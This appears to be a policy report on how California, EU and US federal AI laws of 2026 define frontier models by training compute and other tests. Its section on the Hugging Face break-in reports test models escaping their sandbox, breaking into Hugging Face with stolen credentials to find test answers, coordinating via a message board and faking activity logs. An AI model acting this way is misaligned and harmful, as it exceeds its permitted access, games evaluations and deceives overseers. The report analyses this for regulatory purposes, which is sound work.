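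Distillation also lets developers stay under the line, and it can work much faster than waiting for new methods. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", which gives the student much of the teacher's skill without repeating its training. Suppose the student has 50 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes 6 × 10^24 operations. If a teacher with a trillion parameters generated 2 trillion of those tokens, generating them took another 4 × 10^24. The total is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the line, even if the teacher's own training was far above it.

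SB 53 appears to leave the teacher's training out of the student's total. Its count includes the original run and later changes to "a preceding foundation model", but a student is a new model trained on the teacher's outputs. The first version of New York's bill addressed this by covering distilled models whose training cost more than $5 million. Such a clause is hard to enforce when a different company develops the student, having collected the teacher's answers over the internet, and has no reason to admit it.

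Developers can also move computation from training to use. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 400 billion parameters needs 4 × 10^14 operations to write an answer of 500 tokens. If its owner lets it reason for 500,000 tokens first, trying approaches and checking them, it uses about a thousand times as much computation and will often solve harder problems. The owner can also run many copies that divide the work. None of this adds to the training total. If two companies ran identical models, the one with more chips could do far more, but a law based only on training computation would apply to both in the same way.

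McCandlish expects the gap between computation and ability to widen as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms. He still considers computation essential. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the line. The disclosure was bad news for people who hoped to control AI by monitoring large groups of chips. In the post, backslashN points out that such plans assume small, unmonitored groups of chips will stay harmless for years.

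### The Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 faced a real test in its first year. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with their safety filters switched off. The test network's only route to the internet was a service for fetching software. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached the open internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems with stolen credentials. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave one another notes, and some 700 joined in.

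OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. McCandlish later argued for a lower compute line, saying that reliance on 10^26 had left the incident outside the rules.

The official explanation was different, because Snow was talking about the law's threshold for incidents. SB 53 requires a report when theft of or tampering with a model's weights causes death or injury, when a catastrophic risk results in harm, when loss of control causes death or injury, and when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in injured nobody, and no one has estimated the damage at close to a billion dollars. A model trained with 10^28 operations could have done the same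 thing without meeting any of the first three conditions.

The fourth is less clear. It does not apply during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED takes this to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. But "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, while OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. A stricter regulator might have argued that the test was not designed to elicit this faking, and then asked whether the faking showed an increased risk of catastrophe.

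SB 1047 used the same figure of 10^26, and Wiener believes it would have covered the incident. Its list of reportable events included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that increased the risk of serious harm, even if nobody was hurt. Assuming the models were large enough for either text to apply, whether the incident was reportable depended on how each text defined incidents. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train the models, so McCandlish could be right that they were also under the line, but lowering the line would not have made this break-in reportable.

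Legislators can't easily tell how well the rest of SB 53 is working either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying."

### "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond"

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the shutdown mechanism (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", came out on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the Office of Emergency Services and a panel of outside experts that included Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official.

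*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) makes three main recommendations. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. Companies would report more kinds of incidents and prepare verified ways to shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

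None of the three replaces 10^26 with another number. This emphasis makes sense as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which the governor's office placed among dozens of recent escapes from test environments, because officials had identified the narrow list of incidents as the gap. Independent testing during training would also give the state a source of information besides the developers' own reports.

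But wider duties would still require a definition. The governor's office says the baseline standards should apply to "all AI companies". Read literally, that includes a two-person firm selling a chatbot for dentists, which could hardly afford outside tests at every stage of development. A bill would need to specify which duties apply to which companies. If it borrowed SB 53's definitions, the stronger rules would not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026 either.

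*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, was published eight days before the state's report. It lists which companies the law should cover as one of the early choices that will shape California's policy for years. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to put the state report's recommendations into law, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Department of Technology's first advice on the definitions is also due in January.

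## The European Union's category of models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a lower compute threshold than the American laws, 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, but relies on it less. The Act's strictest rules for model developers are meant for models as capable as the most advanced of the day. A model that passes 10^25 is only presumed to be one of them, and its developer can contest that. The European Commission can add models below the threshold to the category. It can also change the threshold without a new law, whereas California's officials can only advise their legislature to change the state's.

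### Three layers

The Act's broadest category is the AI system, which infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as text, predictions or decisions. The rules for systems depend mostly on what people use them for. A program that ranks job applicants, for example, faces heavy requirements, but the European Commission estimated while preparing the law that 85 per cent of systems would face none.

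A model becomes part of a system when a company adds something like a chat window. The Act calls a model general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but does not explain how to measure either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) conclude that nobody could list all the relevant tasks, so they use a proxy. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a written prompt. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

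The 10^23 figure comes from a passage in the Act's preamble about models with at least a billion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The consultation draft suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its smallest examples, which academics and non-profits had trained for research, were not the kind of model the Act was meant to cover.

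Training compute can misclassify a model in either direction, and the guidelines allow for this. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training used 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model counts as general-purpose even if its training used fewer than 10^23.

| Layer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Infers from inputs how to produce outputs | Depend on use; often none |
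| General-purpose AI model | Significant generality; more than 10^23 operations is an indication | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data |
| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Capabilities that match the most advanced models; presumed above 10^25 operations | The same, plus safety evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

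### How a model enters the top category

Article 51 sets out two ways for a model to enter the top category. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. This test is relative and, according to the Commission's guidelines, does not refer to a fixed level. An unchanged model can therefore pass it one year and fail it two years later.

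Since a relative test is hard to apply, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. When negotiators agreed on this threshold in December 2023, the Commission said it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, then the most advanced models.

The developer has to estimate the total before the main training run begins. Under Article 52 it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, even if training has not finished. In the notification, the developer gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains its method.

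The total includes later training by the same company. It also includes the computation used to generate artificial training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. It does not include the training of the model that generated the data. The distilled student model described earlier would come to exactly 10^25 operations, so the presumption would narrowly not apply. If its teacher's answers were publicly accessible, the total would be 6 × 10^24. Europe's method therefore counts more of the computation behind a distilled model than California's appears to, but it still leaves out the largest part, the training of the teacher.

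A developer that passes the threshold can try to rebut the presumption, usually by showing that its model is well behind the leaders. It has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark scores, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safety measures are not grounds for exemption because, the Commission reasons, a filter may make a dangerous capability less likely to cause harm but does not remove the capability. An exemption ends if the facts behind it change.

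Lawyers disagree about whether high-impact capabilities are enough to put a model in this category. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it, which requires a significant impact on the European market. The Commission's guidelines put a model in the category as soon as it has these capabilities, but let its developer argue that it poses no such risk. In practice the dispute is mainly about the burden of proof, which the Commission's reading places on the developer.

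### Adding models below the threshold

The second route is designation by the Commission, which can put a general-purpose model in the top category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it must consider: the number of parameters, the training data, computation, the kinds of input and output, test results (including how far the model can act on its own and which tools it can use), and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

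These criteria cover some risks that training computation does not capture. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a less advanced model may still pose systemic risks because many people use it or because other software helps it carry out long tasks.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) asks the Commission to use this power on ESM3, a model that designs proteins. Training it took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The paper argues that legislators must have had biological risks in mind, because Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a relevant type of input or output. President Biden's executive order would have easily covered such a model, because its threshold for models trained on biological data was 10^23 operations.

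The argument's weak point is that the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. ESM3 does not meet the guidelines' indicative criterion for these, because it does not generate language, images or video, and the guidelines do not count a model trained only to predict weather as general-purpose. One could reply that designing proteins involves many distinct tasks. But the Commission would also have to compare the dangers of a protein model with those of the best chatbots, and the Act does not say how. The mention of biological sequences may therefore have little effect on specialised biology models, where people probably most expected it to matter.

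### Moving the number

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. It makes these changes through delegated acts, which change specified parts of a law without a full legislative vote. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a delegated act within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

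This is much faster than passing a new law, and Parliament has used its veto before, over nanomaterials in novel foods. But the clause sets no deadline for a review, unlike the Commission's nanomaterial definition, whose deadline the Commission missed. It also lets the Commission judge when a change is "necessary".

The Commission does not seem to have used the power. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25. Legislators revised other parts of the Act that year in a package called the Digital Omnibus but did not change the threshold. There seems to be no public record of the Commission accepting a rebuttal or designating a model.

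The lack of benchmarks matters more than the unchanged number. In principle, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations that matches the world's best has high-impact capabilities and belongs in the systemic-risk category. But the European Commission tells developers of models below 10^25 operations that they are not expected to notify it or follow the safety rules unless it designates their model. The relative test therefore affects models below the threshold only when the Commission applies it.

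Such models may already exist. Many of the Claude models that California's definition misses are probably above the European threshold, but McCandlish said that some took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which could mean fewer than 10^25.

### How many models qualify

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Its list ends in mid-2025, so the number is higher now. Twelve companies developed the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic developed 19 of them. Many of the computation figures are rough. Epoch AI inferred some from test scores, and when it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

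The number of companies fits what the drafters of Europe's safety code expected. The code is voluntary and shows companies how to comply. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who drafted its safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. They assumed this because the definition is relative, and only a few companies can be at the frontier at any time.

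The results of the two tests will increasingly differ if the threshold stays where it is. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a cumulative total of over 200 models above even the American threshold by 2030, but only 11 models released that year with more than a tenth of the computation of the largest run. The difference is large even though the second figure covers only a single year. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with many more models or raise their thresholds.

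The number of models also depends on what counts as one. The Commission treats every version that a company develops from the same main training run as one model, whatever name the company sells it under. This saves companies from redoing their paperwork after each small update. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027, so a version released today under a new name may still have that extra time if it comes from the same training run as one of those models. Outsiders often cannot tell whether it does, because companies rarely publish which run a product came from.

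Official figures would settle some of this, but the Commission has not said how many notifications it has received. Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Without that list, a business that buys access to a model cannot easily check whether the strictest rules apply to that model.

### What the Joint Research Centre's studies propose

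The Joint Research Centre, which helped to write the nanomaterial definition, also supports the Commission on AI. In October 2025 it published six studies by outside researchers on how to identify and classify general-purpose models (Joint Research Centre, 2025). One deals with compute thresholds. Another proposes combining scores from existing benchmarks into a single measure of capability and setting a threshold on it. The Commission could then apply the relative test directly, but someone would have to keep moving the threshold as the best models improved and replace benchmarks that had become too easy.

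Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose a way to measure how widely people use a model, because they argue that some risks grow with use more than with capability. A slight bias in how a model assesses people matters little if a hundred people use it, but could affect a whole labour market if most employers do. A cheap, popular model can create this risk even if it is far from the frontier.

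The studies are evidence for the Commission and do not necessarily reflect its views. They cover the kinds of indicators that Article 51(3) allows the Commission to add, so it now has proposals to work from. The new definition of nanomaterials also followed technical reports, coming seven years after the last of them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The systemic-risk rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*,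 its AI Office still prefers to begin with technical discussions and will use the formal powers if those discussions are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions, so the category already affects what companies must tell the Commission. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, puts the number of recipients at more than 30, though the Commission has not named them all. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly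 in connection with specific incidents.

One of the incidents, the Hugging Face break-in, exposed a different gap in the definition. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Huxiu commentary argues that this may leave out the models that caused the incidents, since companies were still testing them. No compute threshold would close this gap, because a model of any size can be unreleased.

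The exclusion may be narrower than it looks, though only the Court of Justice can settle the question. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, and developers must manage its risks from then on. The Commission also counts some purely internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when a company needs the model to provide a service to customers. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are exempt. The case for applying the rules is strongest for a model that its developer later releases and weakest for an experimental model that the developer tests and then deletes, even if it escapes in the meantime.

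### Criticism from companies and campaigners

Large companies have mostly complained about uncertainty and the burden of the rules. Meta refused to sign the voluntary code in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. That month the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the law. The Commission refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models. The later Digital Omnibus proposed more time for high-risk systems, but as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, it did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over model developers.

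The complaint about uncertainty has some merit. A company can calculate in advance how many operations it will use to train a model, but it cannot know how good its competitors' models will be when the Commission considers a rebuttal. The Commission responds that developers below 10^25 operations have no systemic-risk duties unless it tells them otherwise, which gives companies certainty by setting aside the relative test. Developers above the threshold also have certainty, since their duties continue unless they win an exemption.

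Campaigners are more worried that the Commission will not use its powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes a letter in which researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to act "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models because only about 35 people work on enforcement. A Commission official counted 34 people in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team, out of 145 staff. The Commission has asked for 38 more.

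Staffing affects the definition as well as enforcement. To rule on a rebuttal or designate a model, officials must compare the model with the best of its time, and the Scientific Panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. With a few dozen people and perhaps hundreds of models above the threshold by 2028, the AI Office could spend much of its time deciding which harmless models to remove from the category.

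### Whether to raise the threshold

Raising the threshold seems the obvious remedy. The threshold of 10^25 was about half the compute used to train GPT-4, by Epoch AI's estimate, but only about 2 per cent of what xAI used for Grok-3, released in February 2025. To keep the threshold at half the compute of the largest training run, the Commission would have had to raise it to about 2.3 × 10^26 by then.

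But the Act is concerned with the most capable models, and these no longer always have the largest training runs. A threshold of 2.3 × 10^26 operations would exclude most of the Claude models of 2026 from the presumption, including some that advanced the frontier. Models at the present threshold have also become more capable. At the threefold yearly efficiency gain assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 operations in December 2026 is equivalent to one of about 2.7 × 10^26 in December 2023, nearly 13 times GPT-4's total. A higher threshold could therefore exclude models much more capable than those that first worried legislators.

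The relative test has the same weakness when a developer uses it to leave the category. A model that can help a novice attack a hospital's computers can still do so after a better model appears, yet its developer then has a stronger argument for an exemption. One defence of the relative test is that hospitals can use newer models to find and repair weaknesses in their systems. That may work for software, but it is less convincing for biological weapons, because people cannot quickly develop immunity.

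For now, leaving the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations seems better than raising it, because a company with a harmless model above the threshold has good reason to ask for an exemption, while one with a dangerous model below it has little reason to volunteer for regulation. Adding a measure of capability would be more urgent, so that the best models had to meet the safety rules even if their developers trained them with less compute. The Commission has had the power to do this since the Act came into force, but it is unclear whether it has decided against it or just hasn't acted yet.

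## The 2026 proposals to replace or lower the compute line

If a compute threshold misses capable models, a legislature can lower it, as Anthropic proposed in 2026. Members of Congress wrote several federal definitions of frontier AI that year, and some researchers wanted to stop using compute to define it.

A hypothetical model helps to compare these proposals. It was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and matches the best models in the world, a realistic combination after McCandlish's disclosure. At the prices assumed earlier, the training run costs about $83 million. The developer could be a large laboratory that earns $10 billion a year and spends even more on AI research, or a small firm that earns $10 million and spends $200 million.

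### Anthropic's lower line

Anthropic's proposal, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), would apply to companies that develop models "requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP" and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would cover the large laboratory but not the small firm.

The spending test closes a gap in California's law, which uses revenue alone. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, for example, have raised billions of dollars but have little revenue. Under Anthropic's proposal, such a company would have duties once it spent a billion dollars a year and trained a large enough model.

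A lower line will still become outdated. If training methods keep getting three times as efficient every year, the time t before 10^25 operations can do what 10^26 do today is given by

3^t = 10, so t ≈ 2.1 years

Lowering the line tenfold therefore gains about two years. Even sooner, in about 20 months, a developer could match the hypothetical model using fewer than 10^25 operations. Anthropic expects this problem and suggests that a capability-based threshold may make sense later.

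In October a 37-page draft bill with the same compute line began to circulate. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, cites a Politico Pro report for the connection with Anthropic. The draft never names the company, and Rijo could not confirm who wrote it. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^25 operations. The upper of its two tiers also has a $500 million revenue test. Outside evaluators would grade the most powerful models every 180 days, and a federal court could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. Unlike Anthropic's June proposal, this draft would include the small firm, in the lower tier.

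### Sacks's objection

The draft drew a backlash (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). One critic was David Sacks, an investor whom President Trump had chosen in 2024 to advise him on AI. In a post of 17 October, partly reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

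He is right about the direction. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise, and the price of computation will probably keep falling. The forecast of 103 to 306 models above that line by the end of 2028 also supports his view.

"Most of Silicon Valley" is probably an exaggeration, because most start-ups build products on models that other companies trained. But some start-ups fine-tune those models, so the final text would need an exemption for them like California's.

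Congress could largely meet Sacks's objection by regulating only large companies whose models exceed the compute line, as Anthropic's June proposal does. It would not have to raise the line, a change that would also exempt large laboratories' models trained with the same amount of compute. But a small firm with an equally dangerous model would have no duties.

### The federal bills of the summer

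The main federal texts of the summer kept the state laws' compute line of 10^26 operations. Roll Call (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained or started training such a model and had more than $50 million in revenue the previous year. A large frontier developer must have had more than $500 million.

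The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the lower revenue test does not appear in the state laws. The test widens the gap in coverage of laboratories without revenue, because California exempts them only from the heavier duties, while under this draft they would not be frontier developers at all. The draft's definitions section has no procedure for changing the numbers. The draft would also have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, so California could not have corrected the line itself.

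Obernolte and Trahan then turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced it on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill kept the compute line of 10^26 and dropped the revenue test for frontier developers, but added revenue and spending tests for two higher tiers.

| Text | Compute line | Company test | Large laboratory's model | Small firm's model |
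|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal, June | 10^25 | $500 million a year in AI revenue, or $1 billion a year in AI research | In | Out |
| Leaked draft, September | 10^25 | $500 million in revenue, for the upper tier | In | In, lower tier |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | 10^26 | $50 million in revenue; $500 million for the upper tier | Out | Out |
| FRONTIER Act, July | 10^26 | Over three years, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending for the middle tier; $5 billion and $10 billion for the top tier | Out | Out |

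The large laboratory may still be a frontier developer under the two bills with the higher line if it has trained a bigger model, but that would not make the imaginary model a frontier model.

The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to meet both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold, whereas Anthropic's proposal requires only one or the other. Under the Act, a laboratory that spends $5 billion in three years and sells nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, where it must publish reports on its models but does not need a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

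### A threshold that can only go up

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. The Under Secretary could "increase" the thresholds but not lower them. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, which gives companies time to prepare.

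This restriction defeats part of the clause's purpose. The Under Secretary is supposed to set each threshold where it best separates the models and developers that present catastrophic risk from those that do not, taking "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account. Cheaper hardware may be a reason to raise a compute threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. An Under Secretary who found that 2 × 10^25 operations were now enough to build a dangerous model could not lower the threshold in response, only publish the finding.

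The drafters may have wanted to assure companies that no official would suddenly put them under the law. A notice period gives some of that assurance, and Congress could have allowed officials to lower the compute line with longer notice. The clause lets officials correct a line that covers too much, but not one that covers too little.

The bill's emergency power depends on the same compute line. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The imaginary model is at only 60 per cent of the compute threshold for a "frontier" model, so the Secretary could not suspend it under this power, however imminent the danger.

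Unlike California's list of reportable incidents, the bill's includes losing control of a frontier model even if nobody is hurt, so an escape like the Hugging Face break-in might qualify. Whether the company had to report it could still depend on how much computation the model took to train, which is the problem McCandlish described.

### The bills of November and December

By December, Congress had stronger bills to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act with the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties of this kind. A state could therefore use a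 wider definition than the federal one, which would partly make up for a federal line in the wrong place.

Trahan's revision is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. If the July update clause remains in the text Congress votes on, federal officials will still be unable to lower the line.

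Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes its subject as "frontier artificial intelligence" and gives no threshold. Jacobs calls the bill "built to adapt as the technology changes". According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The tests would therefore cover unreleased models, which the European Act may leave out.

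Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If training efficiency triples each year, it would rise about fivefold in that time, and a developer could match the imaginary model with about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Any compute line in the bill would therefore need its first revision before most of the duties began.

The SAFE AI Act also offers a possible solution. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities". To enforce such a limit, officials would have to measure capability regularly, and they could use the same measurements to decide which models the law covers.

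Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In his news release, carried by Targeted News Service, he promises oversight of "the most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development, as if they were the same thing. But a specialised biology model may be dangerous without being advanced in most respects, and the most advanced model may be well protected.

Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so its definition of such a model would matter more than one in a reporting law. A company just above the line would have to wait for permission that a company just below it would not need. If the line were a number of training operations, some companies would train slightly smaller models to stay below it and put the saved computation into longer reasoning when people use them.

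### The White House reviews

Days before the June draft came out, President Trump signed an order for voluntary reviews by federal agencies of what Roll Call describes as new frontier AI models. Voluntary reviews do not depend much on an exact definition. A company can offer a model that falls below any line and withhold one above it, so the reviews could include either developer's imaginary model if that developer agreed. The likely weakness is that a company with something to hide will not volunteer.

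The scheme has since become harder to distinguish from regulation. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues think Schiff's licensing bill would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. Once companies feel they need approval, they need to know which models the scheme covers. Officials who decide this case by case can respond quickly to a capable model that took little computation to train. But a small firm may not learn it is expected to take part until an official contacts it, and a different administration could choose different models without changing any published rule.

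### A year behind the best

A definition can use a model's position in the field instead of a number of operations. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count general-purpose models and systems as frontier if their performance is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". They recommend a basic level of outside auditing for all developers of such systems and a stricter level for the companies closest to the state of the art. At the stricter level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them.

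The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, uses a similar test. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The imaginary model passes both tests, whichever developer trained it, because it matches the best models.

Nobody has to amend such a definition, since the standard rises as models improve. Companies can also know the standard in advance. A company planning a release in June 2027 would have to compare its model with the best of June 2026, which it can already test. The European Act's standard refers to the most advanced models, so a company can't know in advance which models its own will be compared with.

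The comparison is still difficult, because performance has no single scale. A model might be two years behind the best at writing but level with them at hacking, and a law would have to specify which matters. Laboratories also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so outsiders cannot know the state of the art exactly. The Forum's wording avoids this second problem by considering only widely deployed models, but this sets a lower standard.

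A fixed one-year period can also include very different numbers of models. If progress stopped for a year, every competitor that caught up would become a frontier developer, even though the frontier had not moved. If progress was fast, a dangerous model could leave the category after little more than a year, a weakness that the European Act's relative test shares.

This last fault matters less when the definition is used to choose which systems to audit, as Brundage and colleagues intended. They were recommending audits mostly by private organisations, and it makes sense to send scarce auditors to the newest systems. The fault would matter more if a legislator copied the definition into a law against catastrophic harm.

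### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability test would measure what such a law is about more directly than a compute line does. For example, a statute might cover any model that can break into a specified test network with ordinary tools and $1,000 of computation. Cheaper training would not change this threshold, and a model that met it would still be covered after better ones appeared. The large laboratory's model and the small firm's would receive the same score, so both developers would have duties if the score was high enough.

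A developer would not know a model's score before training it. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, though it notes that part of the effect may come from how researchers score the tests. If the jumps are real, a developer cannot reliably predict from small trial runs whether the full model will cross the line. Ravindran and colleagues see this as a reason to test models in stages as they grow, which would also let a developer prepare for the duties before training ends.

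The drafters would also have to specify the test conditions. A model that fails with $1,000 of computation may succeed with $100,000, and a new tool may give an old model abilities it lacked when tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks for this reason, and want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. A finding that a model is below the line would have to lapse in the same way.

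Someone independent of the developers has to run the test. The July version of the FRONTIER Act already required large developers to choose "risk thresholds" for dangerous capabilities, but only for models that the compute line had brought under the law. If a company could also choose the threshold that determines whether the law applies to it, it could pick one that its models do not reach. A regulator would have to write the tests, keep them secret enough that developers could not train for them, and replace them as they went out of date. If this failed, it would likely be because the agency had too few people to do the work, and an old test would stay in force.

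Testing every model would be impractical, so computation would still be useful for deciding which ones to test. If the line were low, perhaps 10^24 operations, the developer of a harmless model above it would have to run one test instead of a full safety programme. Some dangerous models would still fall below the line, but fewer than if a single line decided both which models to test and which needed the full programme.

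### Rules for companies

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that the rules should apply to companies that spend very large amounts on AI research, however much computation each of their models takes. Many of the precautions regulators want cover a whole company rather than a single model. A company has one security department, for example, so a thief who gets past it may be able to steal several models. Brundage and colleagues likewise recommend auditing a company's practices as a whole, partly because even an unreleased model can do harm.

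Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, which preceded the company's 2026 proposal, gave example thresholds for such a test of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Anthropic asked start-ups for their views on the figures and wanted them reviewed periodically. By June 2026 it had raised its proposed revenue threshold to $500 million, so a statute with the original number would already have differed from what the company wanted.

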